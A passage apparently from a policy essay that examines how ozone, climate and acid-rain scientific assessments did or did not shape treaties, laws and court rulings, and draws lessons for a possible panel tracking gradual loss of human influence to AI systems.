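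Recovery may come later than the 2022 dates because the treaty still lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting chemicals as *feedstocks*, the raw materials for other products. Governments allowed this exemption on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. Together with debris from spacecraft, these leaks could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). That would be about a century after Molina and Rowland's paper, for a problem that governments took seriously and largely solved. The ozone layer can still recover after that long because chlorine leaves the atmosphere by itself once emissions stop, but people who have lost their influence over a government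 may have no comparable process to restore that influence.

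## The climate record: treaties, court rulings and rising emissions

The IPCC completed six rounds of assessment between 1990 and 2023, and governments approved the summaries each time. Over the same period, annual global greenhouse gas emissions rose by more than half. Climate change is therefore a harder test than ozone of the premise that an advisory body's findings change what decision-makers do. Emissions might have risen faster without the reports, so the increase alone doesn't disprove the premise.

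### One report, one treaty?

Supporters of the IPCC often match each report with the agreement that came after it. Magnan, Voss-Stemping and Waisman (2018), in *A new era for the IPCC*, credit the 1990 report with a "decisive role" in creating the UN climate convention, and later reports with pushing governments towards the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The order of events fits, but every pairing has a complication:

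| IPCC report | What people credit it with | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The climate convention, 1992 | The UN was already considering a convention in 1988 |
| 1995 | The Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Governments agreed to negotiate binding targets about eight months before they approved the report's main finding |
| 2001 | More attention to adaptation | The United States rejected Kyoto two months after approving the first volume |
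| 2007 | The 2°C goal, 2009–10 | European environment ministers had adopted 2°C in 1996 |
| 2013–14 | The Paris Agreement, 2015 | Small island states had campaigned for the 1.5°C goal for years |

In 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the new panel for recommendations and for "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate", according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025). Diplomats were therefore already considering a treaty before the panel produced the report that supposedly led to it. The Kyoto talks began with the Berlin Mandate of April 1995. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* describes the panel's reports as influential in Berlin, but it must mean the earlier reports, because delegates did not agree to call the human influence on climate "discernible" until that November.

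In a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Part V* (2022), the sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist call the report-by-report story far too simple. In that story, knowledge flows in one direction, from scientists to politicians, who then act on it. But governments help decide what the reports cover, so a report partly reflects what they already wanted to know, and an agreement that follows may have the same cause as the report.

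Scholars disagree about how much influence remains once this is taken into account. Shardul Agrawala argued in 1998 that neither the convention nor Kyoto would have been possible without the IPCC. He noted that the fossil fuel industry paid lobby groups to look for weaknesses in the IPCC's reports, which it would hardly have done if the reports had no effect. The lobbying is good evidence that the companies feared the reports, but companies can misjudge a threat. Reiner Grundmann replied that too many other things influence climate policy for anyone to separate cause from effect. Kari De Pryck went further in 2018, arguing that people assert the link between reports and policies without demonstrating it, and that the IPCC's self-image depends on that link.

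A comparison between countries supports the sceptics. Germany and the United States had the same IPCC report in 1990. That year Germany set a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by at least 25 per cent by 2005, whereas in 1992 the United States insisted that the convention contain no binding limits. The report can't explain this difference, but it could still have made it easier for undecided countries to agree to a treaty.

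The IPCC's influence is easier to trace in the technical parts of the treaties. Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol requires countries to estimate their emissions with methods the IPCC has accepted, and to convert methane and other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents using the IPCC's figures. Without a common conversion, negotiators could not have given each country a single target for six gases. A panel on gradual disempowerment might have its first real effect in the same way, by giving governments a common method for counting the decisions they hand to AI systems.

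### The 1.5°C report

The 2018 special report *Global Warming of 1.5°C* is the best case for tracing influence because it covered a narrow subject and governments responded quickly.

Governments asked for the assessment when they adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. They had promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but many had little idea what the lower figure would involve. They therefore invited the IPCC to compare the two and describe ways of staying within 1.5°C. Lidskog and Sundqvist note that this was a more specific task than usual, and that hardly anyone had studied how to meet the lower limit. The request led researchers to produce many of the missing studies in the next two years, and these made up much of the research that the assessment summarised. This is encouraging for a subject like human influence, where so few studies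 exist.

*Global Warming of 1.5°C* found that 2°C of warming would be considerably worse than 1.5°C. At 1.5°C, the world would lose 70 to 90 per cent of its warm-water coral reefs, and at 2°C more than 99 per cent. Several governments later adopted the report's date of around 2050 for *net zero*, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add.

Although the four governments refused to "welcome" the report in Katowice, the conference's final text welcomed its "timely completion" and invited countries to make use of it. At talks in Bonn the following June, Saudi Arabia resisted further formal discussion of the findings, and discussion in the UN process largely ended. But by then, several governments were using the report at home.

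The clearest chain of events from the report to legislation is in Britain. A week after the report came out, ministers asked the Climate Change Committee for advice on a net-zero target. The committee recommended one for 2050 in May 2019, and Parliament made it law in June, replacing a target of an 80 per cent cut. But a minister had announced in April 2018 that the government would seek this advice once the IPCC had reported, so the report gave the government a date and a justification for something it was already considering.

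New Zealand's 2019 climate law required methane from farming and waste to fall by 24 to 47 per cent by 2050, a range taken directly from the report's scenarios for agricultural methane. Parliament can change a target set this way, and in late 2025 a different government moved to reduce it to 14 to 24 per cent.

The link is weaker elsewhere. The European Commission cited the report when it proposed a net-zero goal for the EU in November 2018, but EU leaders had already asked for a long-term strategy that March. China promised in 2020 to reach carbon neutrality before 2060, and India set its target for 2070. In 2017, before the report, Sweden had passed a law requiring net zero by 2045, and the Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. The report also came out during a wave of protest. Greta Thunberg began her school strike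 in August 2018, two months before publication, and the movement that followed used the report constantly.

Countries with some kind of net-zero target accounted for about 16 per cent of the world economy in June 2019 and about 90 per cent by late 2021. The report is probably a large part of why 2050 became the standard date and 1.5°C the standard goal. It probably also brought forward the British and New Zealand laws by a year or more. Nobody can show that it caused most of the other targets, and a target for 2050 places little burden on the government that announces it.

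Lidskog and Sundqvist also criticise what the report presented as possible. Many of its scenarios relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which nobody had tried on a large scale. They think the report was bold about technology and conservative about economic and social change. If governments adopted the 1.5°C goal partly because scenarios showed a way to reach it without much social change, the report may have made the goal more popular by making it look easier than it was.

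### Emissions and expected warming

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, according to the IPCC's 2022 report. In 2025 it emitted 58.4 billion tonnes, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose annual *Emissions Gap Report* compares what countries are doing with what their climate goals require. Over the past decade, 63 countries together cut their emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

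Emissions rose by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. If the earlier rate had continued, the world would have emitted about 64 billion tonnes in 2025, over 5 billion more than it did. Emissions in 2025 were about level with 2024, but UNEP considers it too early to call this a peak because the estimate is uncertain by 5.5 billion tonnes either way. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels still increased, but a fall in land-use emissions offset the increase. Land-use emissions fell partly because 2024 had been an exceptional year for wildfires.

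Projections of future warming have improved more than emissions have:

| When researchers made the projection | Warming expected by 2100 under the policies then in force |
|---|---|
| Around 2015 | About 4°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C |

The first figure comes from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's coverage of UNEP's 2025 report. Climate Action Tracker, another research group, estimated 3.6°C at the time of the Paris summit, so the improvement since then could be nearer 0.8°C than 1.2°C. Some of that improvement is also a correction to the forecasts, because forecasters a decade ago expected fossil fuel use to grow faster than it did and the world to build less solar and wind power than it has.

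The 0.3°C drop in projected warming between 2024 and 2025 also overstates progress. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of it to a change in UNEP's method and estimates that America's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that warming would reach 2.6°C if countries keep all their latest pledges, compared with the 2.3 to 2.5°C that UNEP projected a year earlier.

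UNEP changed its benchmark for the emissions gap in 2026 because it concluded that the world could no longer avoid clearly exceeding 1.5°C. In the new benchmark, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, which leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes between pledged and necessary emissions in 2035. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes under the 2025 benchmark, which assumed that countries had begun cutting emissions in 2020. UNEP published both numbers, but anyone who compares only the headline figures could think that countries had closed a third of the gap. A panel that tracked human influence for decades would face the same temptation to replace a limit once governments had passed it.

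### What climate laws achieved

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) made the best-known estimate of what climate laws have achieved. They used data from 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 to test whether a country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP fell after it passed more climate laws. They controlled for permanent differences between countries, changes that affected every country in the same year, and factors such as income and the weather.

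On average, each new law lowered emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78 per cent during its first three years and by 1.79 per cent after that. If the effects multiply, a country with ten older laws would emit about 17 per cent less than it would have without them:

*1 − (1 − 0.0179)¹⁰ ≈ 0.17*

Eskander and Fankhauser estimated that climate laws worldwide had reduced carbon dioxide emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, more than the United States emitted that year. They estimated the total reduction from 1999 to 2016 at 38 billion tonnes, about one year of global emissions.

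The method gives a minor efficiency rule the same weight as a national carbon tax. A government may also find it easier to pass climate laws when its coal industry is already shrinking, in which case some of the fall that the researchers attribute to the laws would have happened anyway.

The IPCC's 2022 report also gives 5.9 billion tonnes for 2016, but it took that number from Eskander and Fankhauser, so it doesn't independently confirm their result. The report's other estimate, at least 1.8 billion tonnes a year, comes from adding up separate studies of particular measures, such as carbon prices and efficiency standards. This is a minimum because many policies have never been carefully studied. The IPCC concluded with medium confidence that policies were avoiding several billion tonnes a year.

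These studies examine climate laws, not IPCC assessments. A parliament can pass such a law because of an IPCC report, but also to reduce air pollution, depend less on imported gas or help a domestic battery industry. The IPCC's share of the credit might therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to a large fraction.

The IPCC would have been worth funding even if it deserved credit for only a very small share of the 38 billion tonnes of avoided emissions. Voluntary contributions to the panel over its whole history total about $220 million, estimated from the size of the American share. If the IPCC deserves credit for 1 per cent of the avoided emissions, each tonne it prevented cost about 58 cents. The real cost is higher because thousands of scientists work for the panel unpaid, but even ten times that amount would be cheap compared with most climate policies. This justifies funding a panel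 but not relying on one, since other causes would account for the remaining 99 per cent.

### Did the reports bend the curve?

The favourable reading is that governments needed to agree on what was happening to the climate in order to negotiate for thirty years, and the IPCC gave them that agreement. Climate goals led to laws and subsidies, the subsidies helped to make solar panels cheap, and expected warming fell by around a degree. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, also cites the first global stocktake in 2023, which drew heavily on IPCC findings and led countries to promise a transition away from fossil fuels, a commitment no earlier UN climate summit had mentioned.

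The unfavourable reading starts with the IPCC's most recent synthesis. In its opening lines, quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), the panel acknowledges that global emissions "have continued to increase". Governments had agreed on the basic science for most of the period in which emissions rose. "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions," said Anne Olhoff, a UNEP report author, quoted in *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026). In November 2026 the UN summit in Antalya collapsed without its main decision because the European Union insisted on repeating the 2023 promise on fossil fuels and other countries would not accept it, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU's tactics, and many developing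 countries had their own complaints about finance, but three more years of evidence had evidently not made it easier for governments to agree on the fossil fuel wording.

Both readings can be true, because one compares emissions with what they might have been and the other with what they needed to be. The favourable reading is weak at its first step, the link between IPCC reports and solar subsidies. Germany's subsidies did a great deal to create the market for solar power. IPCC reports helped to justify such subsidies, but the coalition that introduced them included the Green party, which would have wanted them anyway. Chinese manufacturers then cut costs for commercial reasons.

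The unfavourable reading fits the later reports better than the first ones. De Pryck says in Green European Journal's *Why the IPCC Can’t Escape Climate Politics* that the panel's difficulties have come less from a lack of information than from disagreement over how to interpret the findings and turn them into policy. If so, a seventh report confirming the same result will add little. Gradual disempowerment is at a much earlier stage, where information is lacking, so a first credible finding could matter more than the IPCC's next one, though the prospects after a third or fourth such finding are less promising.

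### How findings acquired legal force

IPCC findings have had some of their most direct effects through courts, which can order a government to act even when its ministers do not want to.

In 2013 the Dutch foundation Urgenda sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. Its case relied on the IPCC's 2007 report, in which rich countries as a group cut emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020 in scenarios with a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The Netherlands had earlier aimed for 30 per cent but then lowered its target. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, based on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam years early. Emissions in 2020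 were roughly at the required level, helped by the pandemic and a mild winter.

The IPCC had only described what meeting a goal would require. It was the court that imposed an obligation, and it chose the lowest figure in the range because it did not want to make policy beyond the legal minimum. The Dutch state also argued that the country produced only about half a per cent of world emissions, so its efforts would hardly matter. The judges rejected this, reasoning that every country has to do its part.

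The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly in April 2024, in a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women. It held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life, partly because it had never set a national carbon budget. The judges relied extensively on IPCC reports. They admitted the association's claim but not those of the four women who had sued as individuals, because none had shown that the harm affected her intensely enough.

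That distinction could matter for gradual disempowerment, because an association might be able to bring a case that no single citizen could. But it would need a substitute for a carbon budget. The judges could require Switzerland to do its part because tonnes of carbon dioxide add up to a global total, which governments can divide among themselves. Nobody has a comparable total for human influence. A ruling can also meet political resistance. In June 2024, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

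In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested at Vanuatu's urging. The judges concluded unanimously that states have a legal duty to protect the climate, under customary law as well as the climate treaties, and that states may have to pay compensation if they breach it. They treated IPCC reports as the best available science, on which the participating governments had agreed. They also found that scientists can work out each state's share of total emissions, even though the harm comes from all states' emissions together. The opinion is not binding, but national judges can cite it.

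Government approval of IPCC summaries seems to help in such cases, since a state can hardly dispute in court a text its own delegates accepted. The UN AI Panel's reports lack that advantage.

The United States is the main example of a finding losing its legal force. In December 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, relying mainly on assessments by the IPCC and two American bodies. Under the Clean Air Act, this *endangerment finding* required the agency to limit emissions from new cars, and it supported later rules for power stations. Industry groups argued in court that the agency had delegated its judgement to outsiders. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2012, saying that the agency need not "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it deals with a scientific question.

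The agency repealed the finding in February 2026, along with the limits for vehicles. Five months earlier, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. But the agency based the repeal mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to regulate vehicles because of global climate change, so it did not have to show that the assessments were wrong. States and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court.

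### Should scientists be able to prescribe?

In December 2023, during the UN climate summit in Dubai, five IPCC lead authors told the Guardian that scientists should be allowed to prescribe policies and possibly oversee how governments carry them out (Neslen, 2023, *We need power to prescribe climate policy, IPCC scientists say*). Sonia Seneviratne, a vice-chair of the physical science group, argued that once politicians have set a goal, scientists must at some point tell them that certain policies are necessary to reach it. Gert-Jan Nabuurs, who had helped lead chapters of three reports, complained that countries were gaining influence over the panel while authors could not make "hard statements on what should be done" (Salon, 2023, *Climate scientists need power to prescribe climate policies*).

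Seneviratne's argument is stronger than it may first appear, because if a government has promised to limit warming to 1.5°C and only a few combinations of policies would achieve it, telling the government so is close to reporting a calculation. Lidskog and Sundqvist reach a similar conclusion from the way the Paris Agreement works. Each country now sets its own targets, so ministers need advice on which measures would work in their circumstances, and a global report gives them little of that. The political scientist David Victor, who led part of the 2014 report, thought that avoiding controversy had made the IPCC largely irrelevant to climate policy.

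But more than one set of policies can usually meet a target. A country could close its coal plants quickly and keep its cattle, or do the opposite, and the choice determines whether the burden falls on miners or farmers. Scientists have no special authority to make that choice. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, also believes that many people resist climate policies because they feel the policies are imposed on them, according to The Hitavada's *‘World in worse situation due to inaction’*. Instructions from an international panel would probably add to that resentment. Worrall's *Green Dictatorship*, a hostile commentary on the Guardian article, presented the proposal as a bid for total control.

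Other IPCC authors object for practical reasons. Joyashree Roy, an economist who helped lead a chapter of the latest assessment, argued in a response reprinted in Worrall's post that the panel was already becoming more independent, and that turning it into an overseer would lead to "fragmented decisions". The Irish Examiner's *Climate politics is more complex and urgent than ever* attributes the panel's authority to its neutrality, its search for consensus and governments' sense that the reports are theirs. Governments have been unable to agree on a publication date, so they would be unlikely to approve instructions to themselves. If they stopped approving the summaries, judges could no longer treat IPCC findings as facts that the state had already accepted, and the panel might lose more influence in the courts than it gained by giving advice.

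Yamina Saheb, another lead author, proposed a milder version. She wanted a system in which "scientists make recommendations and then you track them", with governments first signing off on what they will do. UNEP already does part of this, having compared promises with emissions in seventeen annual reports, but no government is obliged to respond. Britain has come closer to Saheb's idea at the national level. The Climate Change Committee reports on progress every year, and ministers must respond in Parliament, so they can't reject its advice quietly.

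## Why some assessments lead to action and others do not

Governments have almost eliminated CFCs, while annual greenhouse gas emissions are more than 50% higher than in 1990. Scientists did careful work on both problems, so the quality of the assessments can't explain much of the difference. People who have compared the two cases mostly attribute it to the problems themselves, above all to the cost of solving them.

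### What Montreal had that Kyoto lacked

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the United States largely decided the fate of both treaties by following its own interests. He compares what prominent analysts expected each treaty to bring the country, in billions of dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
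| Montreal's cuts, with the US acting alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto's cuts, with the US acting alone | 0 | 325 |

On these figures, each dollar spent under Montreal would return about $170, and each dollar spent under Kyoto about 4 cents. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. The Senate's votes were consistent with these estimates. In 1987 it voted 80 to 2 to urge President Reagan to seek deep cuts in CFCs, and in 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries.

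The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Sunstein took the Montreal estimates from *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), by the economist Scott Barrett, who got them from the EPA. The agency counted skin cancers as far ahead as 2165 and used a low discount rate, the annual percentage by which economists shrink future benefits. At 2 per cent, $1,000 of benefit a century from now counts as $138 today, but at 5 per cent as less than $8. Sunstein acknowledges that a low rate would make climate action look far better too. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, expected Kyoto's cuts to be worth their total cost, provided countries made them where they were cheapest. Kyoto's benefits also look small partly because the treaty was weak. By one estimate, it would have lowered warming by 0.03°C by 2100.

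Whether the estimates were right matters less for explaining what governments did than whether officials believed something like them. The best evidence that they did comes from countries that changed sides. Britain resisted limits on CFCs, which its largest chemical company exported, but later championed limits on greenhouse gases. By 1997 British emissions were already 5 per cent below their 1990 level, so the British target was easier to meet than it looked. General attitudes towards environmental treaties can't explain why Britain and the United States swapped positions.

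Other differences helped make ozone depletion easier to address than climate change. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. Shoppers could give up spray cans with little trouble. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from power stations, cars, farms and cement works everywhere, and Magraw (2008) thinks Sunstein underestimates how much this matters. People could also easily picture skin cancer and the loss of a protective shield.

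The treaties differed in design as well. Montreal restricted trade with countries that did not join. It gave developing countries more time to comply and later helped them pay for compliance. Kyoto had no trade penalties and set no limits for developing countries. Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein does on enforcement and on the danger that a polluting industry will move to a country without limits.

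The 2016 Kigali agreement on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) allows a rough test of these explanations. HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFC use by more than 80 per cent over about three decades, and the US Senate approved the deal in 2022. HFCs had few producers and available substitutes, and the treaty could penalise countries outside it. Governments dealt with this climate problem much as they had dealt with CFCs, but the same climate science had not led them to set comparable limits on carbon dioxide.

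Assessment still mattered, because governments had to learn what their interests were. In 1987 the EPA wanted deep cuts in CFCs and Reagan's budget office opposed them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that the benefits of avoiding deaths would far outweigh the costs. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the study a major break. Its finding depended on estimates of how much ozone CFCs would destroy and how many cancers would follow. Sunstein himself credits the assessments of 1986 and 1988 with preparing the way for the treaty, although the 1988 assessment came six months after the signing.

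Costs and benefits therefore explain why governments reacted so differently to good science, but not how they would have reacted without it. The two treaties differ in at least five ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most, and Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from them.

### Relevant, credible and fair

Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere studied a wider range of cases, from North Atlantic fisheries to drought forecasts in southern Africa. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues concluded that people use expert information when they judge it to be salient, credible and legitimate. Information is *salient* if it bears on a choice they face, *credible* if it meets their standards of scientific evidence, and *legitimate* if the experts produced it fairly and took account of different people's values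 and circumstances. The comparative studies in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell and colleagues, also found these qualities important to an assessment's influence.

An assessment that seriously lacks one of these qualities can have little influence even if it has the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s had scientific weight, but the countries in the biodiversity convention largely ignored it. The UN Environment Programme had commissioned it for them without their formal request, and they had little interest in the questions it addressed. Delegates from developing countries doubted the early IPCC process because it included so few of their own scientists.

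The qualities can also conflict. Letting officials help choose the questions makes the answers more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect political interference. Scientists who shut officials out protect their own reputation but may spend years on questions nobody needs answered. The IPCC has leaned towards involving governments, and the UN AI Panel towards keeping them out.

One weakness of this research is that it can explain any outcome afterwards. If a government ignores a report, one can always say that it did not find the report relevant enough. A government's judgement may also reflect its interests. An oil exporter that dislikes a finding may call the process unfair, but its complaint is weak evidence about the process. Cash and colleagues do not treat the three qualities as objective, and they observe that people tend to trust information that others already trust.

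The research also explains why assessments get attention better than it explains why they lead to action. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) reviewed eight assessments and identified 11 elements of a good one, including a clear mandate, enough money and independent review. According to the report, an assessment with these elements is more likely to inform its audience, but that is a more modest result than changing what the audience does. The IPCC has most of these elements, and a minister can regard its reports as relevant, credible and fair and still approve a coal mine. Relevance, credibility and fairness seem close to necessary for influence, but they are not sufficient.

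### Two responses to acid rain

The history of acid rain suggests that governments may not even need a good assessment to act. Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and falls with rain or snow hundreds of kilometres away. By 1980 the acid had killed the fish in many lakes in Scandinavia and North America.

That year the US Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to study the problem for ten years. It cost about half a billion dollars and produced much good research. In *NAPAP*, Russell judges that its influence on the law Congress eventually passed was "virtually nil". He blames the programme for putting research ahead of assessment and for communicating its results late and badly, but he also blames politicians who wanted a law more than an explanation. NAPAP published its final integrated assessment only after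 Congress had acted. Many ecologists had already lost confidence in the programme because they thought its 1987 interim report played down the damage.

The 1990 law roughly halved the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let companies trade permits so they could make the cuts where they were cheapest. Over the next three decades, emissions from power stations fell by more than 90 per cent. President George H. W. Bush had promised action, senators from the north-east had wanted it for years, and trading had made the cuts cheaper. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* treats the law as the programme's legacy. Years of publicity about acid rain may have helped, but the timing makes Russell's account more convincing.

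In 1985 many European governments agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent each, and in the early 1990s negotiators were considering a uniform cut of 60 per cent. Results from a computer model called RAINS persuaded them to adopt a more complex plan instead. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, based near Vienna and backed by countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain, had been developing the model since 1983. RAINS traced sulphur from each country's chimneys to the places where it fell, and estimated what each country would pay to emit less.

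It compared the result with *critical loads*, the amount of acid an ecosystem can absorb each year without long-term damage. Limestone soils neutralise acid and granite soils do not, so the harm done by a tonne of sulphur could range from almost none to severe, depending on where it fell. In 1990 about 30 per cent of ecosystems were receiving more than their critical load. Under one of the scenarios that negotiators requested in 1992, the figure would fall to 7 per cent. With minor changes, that scenario became the basis for the treaty that governments signed in Oslo in 1994. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) estimates that the treaty saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts.

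Hordijk and Amann both led work on the model, so they have a reason to rate its influence highly. But the treaty's unequal national targets are hard to explain without that influence, because diplomats working without the model had preferred equal percentages. Governments trusted the model partly because they had checked the data on their own countries, and partly because no single country's scientists had built it.

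Assessments seem to influence how governments act much more than whether they act. RAINS had an advantage over NAPAP because European governments had already decided to cut sulphur and wanted to know how to divide the cuts, whereas Americans were still arguing about whether to cut at all. The ozone treaty's technology panel also did its best work after governments had committed themselves.

### When more research prolongs an argument

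In a 2004 article, *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse*, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued that nature is complicated enough to supply each side of a dispute with sound facts. An ecologist who worries about genes spreading from modified crops and a biologist who values higher yields may both be doing good science on different questions. More research then gives both sides more material, and it can also increase uncertainty. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the United States planned to bury nuclear waste, further studies of how fast water moves through the rock widened the range of estimates.

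Sarewitz concludes that people should first argue openly about their values, then use science to pursue what they have agreed on. If they start with the science, politicians can postpone a difficult choice by ordering another study, and scientists have little reason to object.

DuPont's sudden change of mind in March 1988 fits Sarewitz's argument rather well, though it looks like a counterexample. The company had already settled what would count as a reason to act in 1975, when it promised to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful.

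His advice is harder to follow when people don't know there is anything to argue about. Nobody could have debated how much ozone to protect before Molina and Rowland found that CFCs threatened it. Gradual disempowerment is partly in the same position. The first measurements could start a debate that few people are having now, but later ones might only give libertarians and trade unionists more figures to defend their different ideas of influence. Governments could reduce that risk by stating beforehand what they would do in response to a given result, as DuPont did.

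### Knowing where the danger lies

Countries that agree on values may still not act if each would rather let the others pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how such cooperation depends on what people know about the danger. They put students into groups of ten to play for real money. Each player had 20 chips, ten that cost 10 cents each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

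When players know that the threshold is 150, it makes sense for each to contribute if the others do. A fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6, or €5.25 after the 5 cents the player gets back for each chip. Holding back would cost €15. The players therefore face a coordination problem, which they can solve by agreeing who gives what. The great majority of the groups that knew the threshold reached it. Groups did about as well when they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

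In other groups the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Suppose a group has contributed 150. One more €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it, and returns another 5 cents. The player pays €1 for a benefit of 20 cents, while the group gains €2. Everyone would be better off if everyone gave, but each player does better by holding back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and cooperation collapsed. Players in these groups also tended to pledge less than they had proposed for the group, and then to give less than they had pledged.

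In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty. In theory there is a dividing line below which cooperation should survive. With the payoffs of the first experiment, a player whose group has reached the top of the range has no reason to hold back a €1 chip as long as:

*€15 ÷ width of the range ≥ €0.95*

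The range can therefore be only about 16 chips wide, or roughly 5 per cent either side of 150. The players behaved much as the theory predicted, cooperating when the uncertainty was small and failing when it was large.

The players in these experiments were students with a few euros at stake. Unlike these players, governments can punish each other, bargain for decades and change their leaders, and few real dangers have such a sharp threshold. Still, the experiments suggest that a vague warning of disaster is a poor basis for cooperation, even among people who believe it. In later experiments, groups did especially badly when they did not even know the odds. Groups gave more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when the harm was gradual, though often not enough to avert disaster. Early offers to share the burden fairly also helped.

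Nobody knows whether gradual disempowerment has a threshold, and no panel could soon locate one to within 5 per cent. Giving a false number would destroy a panel's credibility once somebody checked. But governments can create a sharp penalty where there is no natural one. The Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, although no scientist had found a threshold at that level, and its trade restrictions gave countries something definite to lose by staying out.

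### A duty to respond

Britain has tried to make advice harder to ignore without giving experts the power to make rules. The Climate Change Act of 2008 set a long-term target for emissions and required a series of *carbon budgets*, each limiting the country's total emissions over five years. The Climate Change Committee, a small body of independent experts, recommends the level of each budget about twelve years ahead. Ministers then propose a figure, and Parliament votes on it. If ministers propose a different figure from the committee's, they must publish their reasons.

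The government must also reply by mid-October to the progress report the committee publishes each summer. The Act separately requires ministers to prepare policies that will meet the budgets and to explain those policies to Parliament.

Campaigners have twice persuaded the High Court to enforce that duty. In July 2022 a judge found the government's net-zero strategy unlawful, because the minister who approved it had too little information about what each policy would contribute. The cuts that officials had quantified came to only about 95 per cent of those needed for the sixth budget, and the strategy presented to Parliament left this out. In May 2024 the court found the replacement plan unlawful too, because the minister had assumed that every policy would succeed in full. The government published another in October 2025. Both judges enforced targets that Parliament had chosen, and neither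 ordered ministers to follow the committee's advice.

Governments of different parties adopted the recommended level for each of the first six budgets. Alina Averchenkova and colleagues studied parliamentary debates from 2008 to 2018 and found that politicians across the parties drew on the committee's work. British emissions are now about half what they were in 1990. Much of the fall came from replacing coal in power stations, which began before the Act, so the committee can't take credit for most of it. The committee has had more success getting governments to adopt targets than policies to meet them. In 2024 it found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target.

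Only a few MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, six years after a Conservative government put the net-zero target into law. Reform UK also wants to abandon that target. The Climate Change Committee's influence has depended on cross-party agreement, which no longer exists, and a future Parliament could abolish the committee by repealing the Act.

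A similar committee on human influence could report each year on how far automated public offices still respond to elected governments, and ministers would have to reply. This would be worth having, but without a target like the one the British courts could enforce, ministers would have no duty beyond writing the reply.

### A report that the law required

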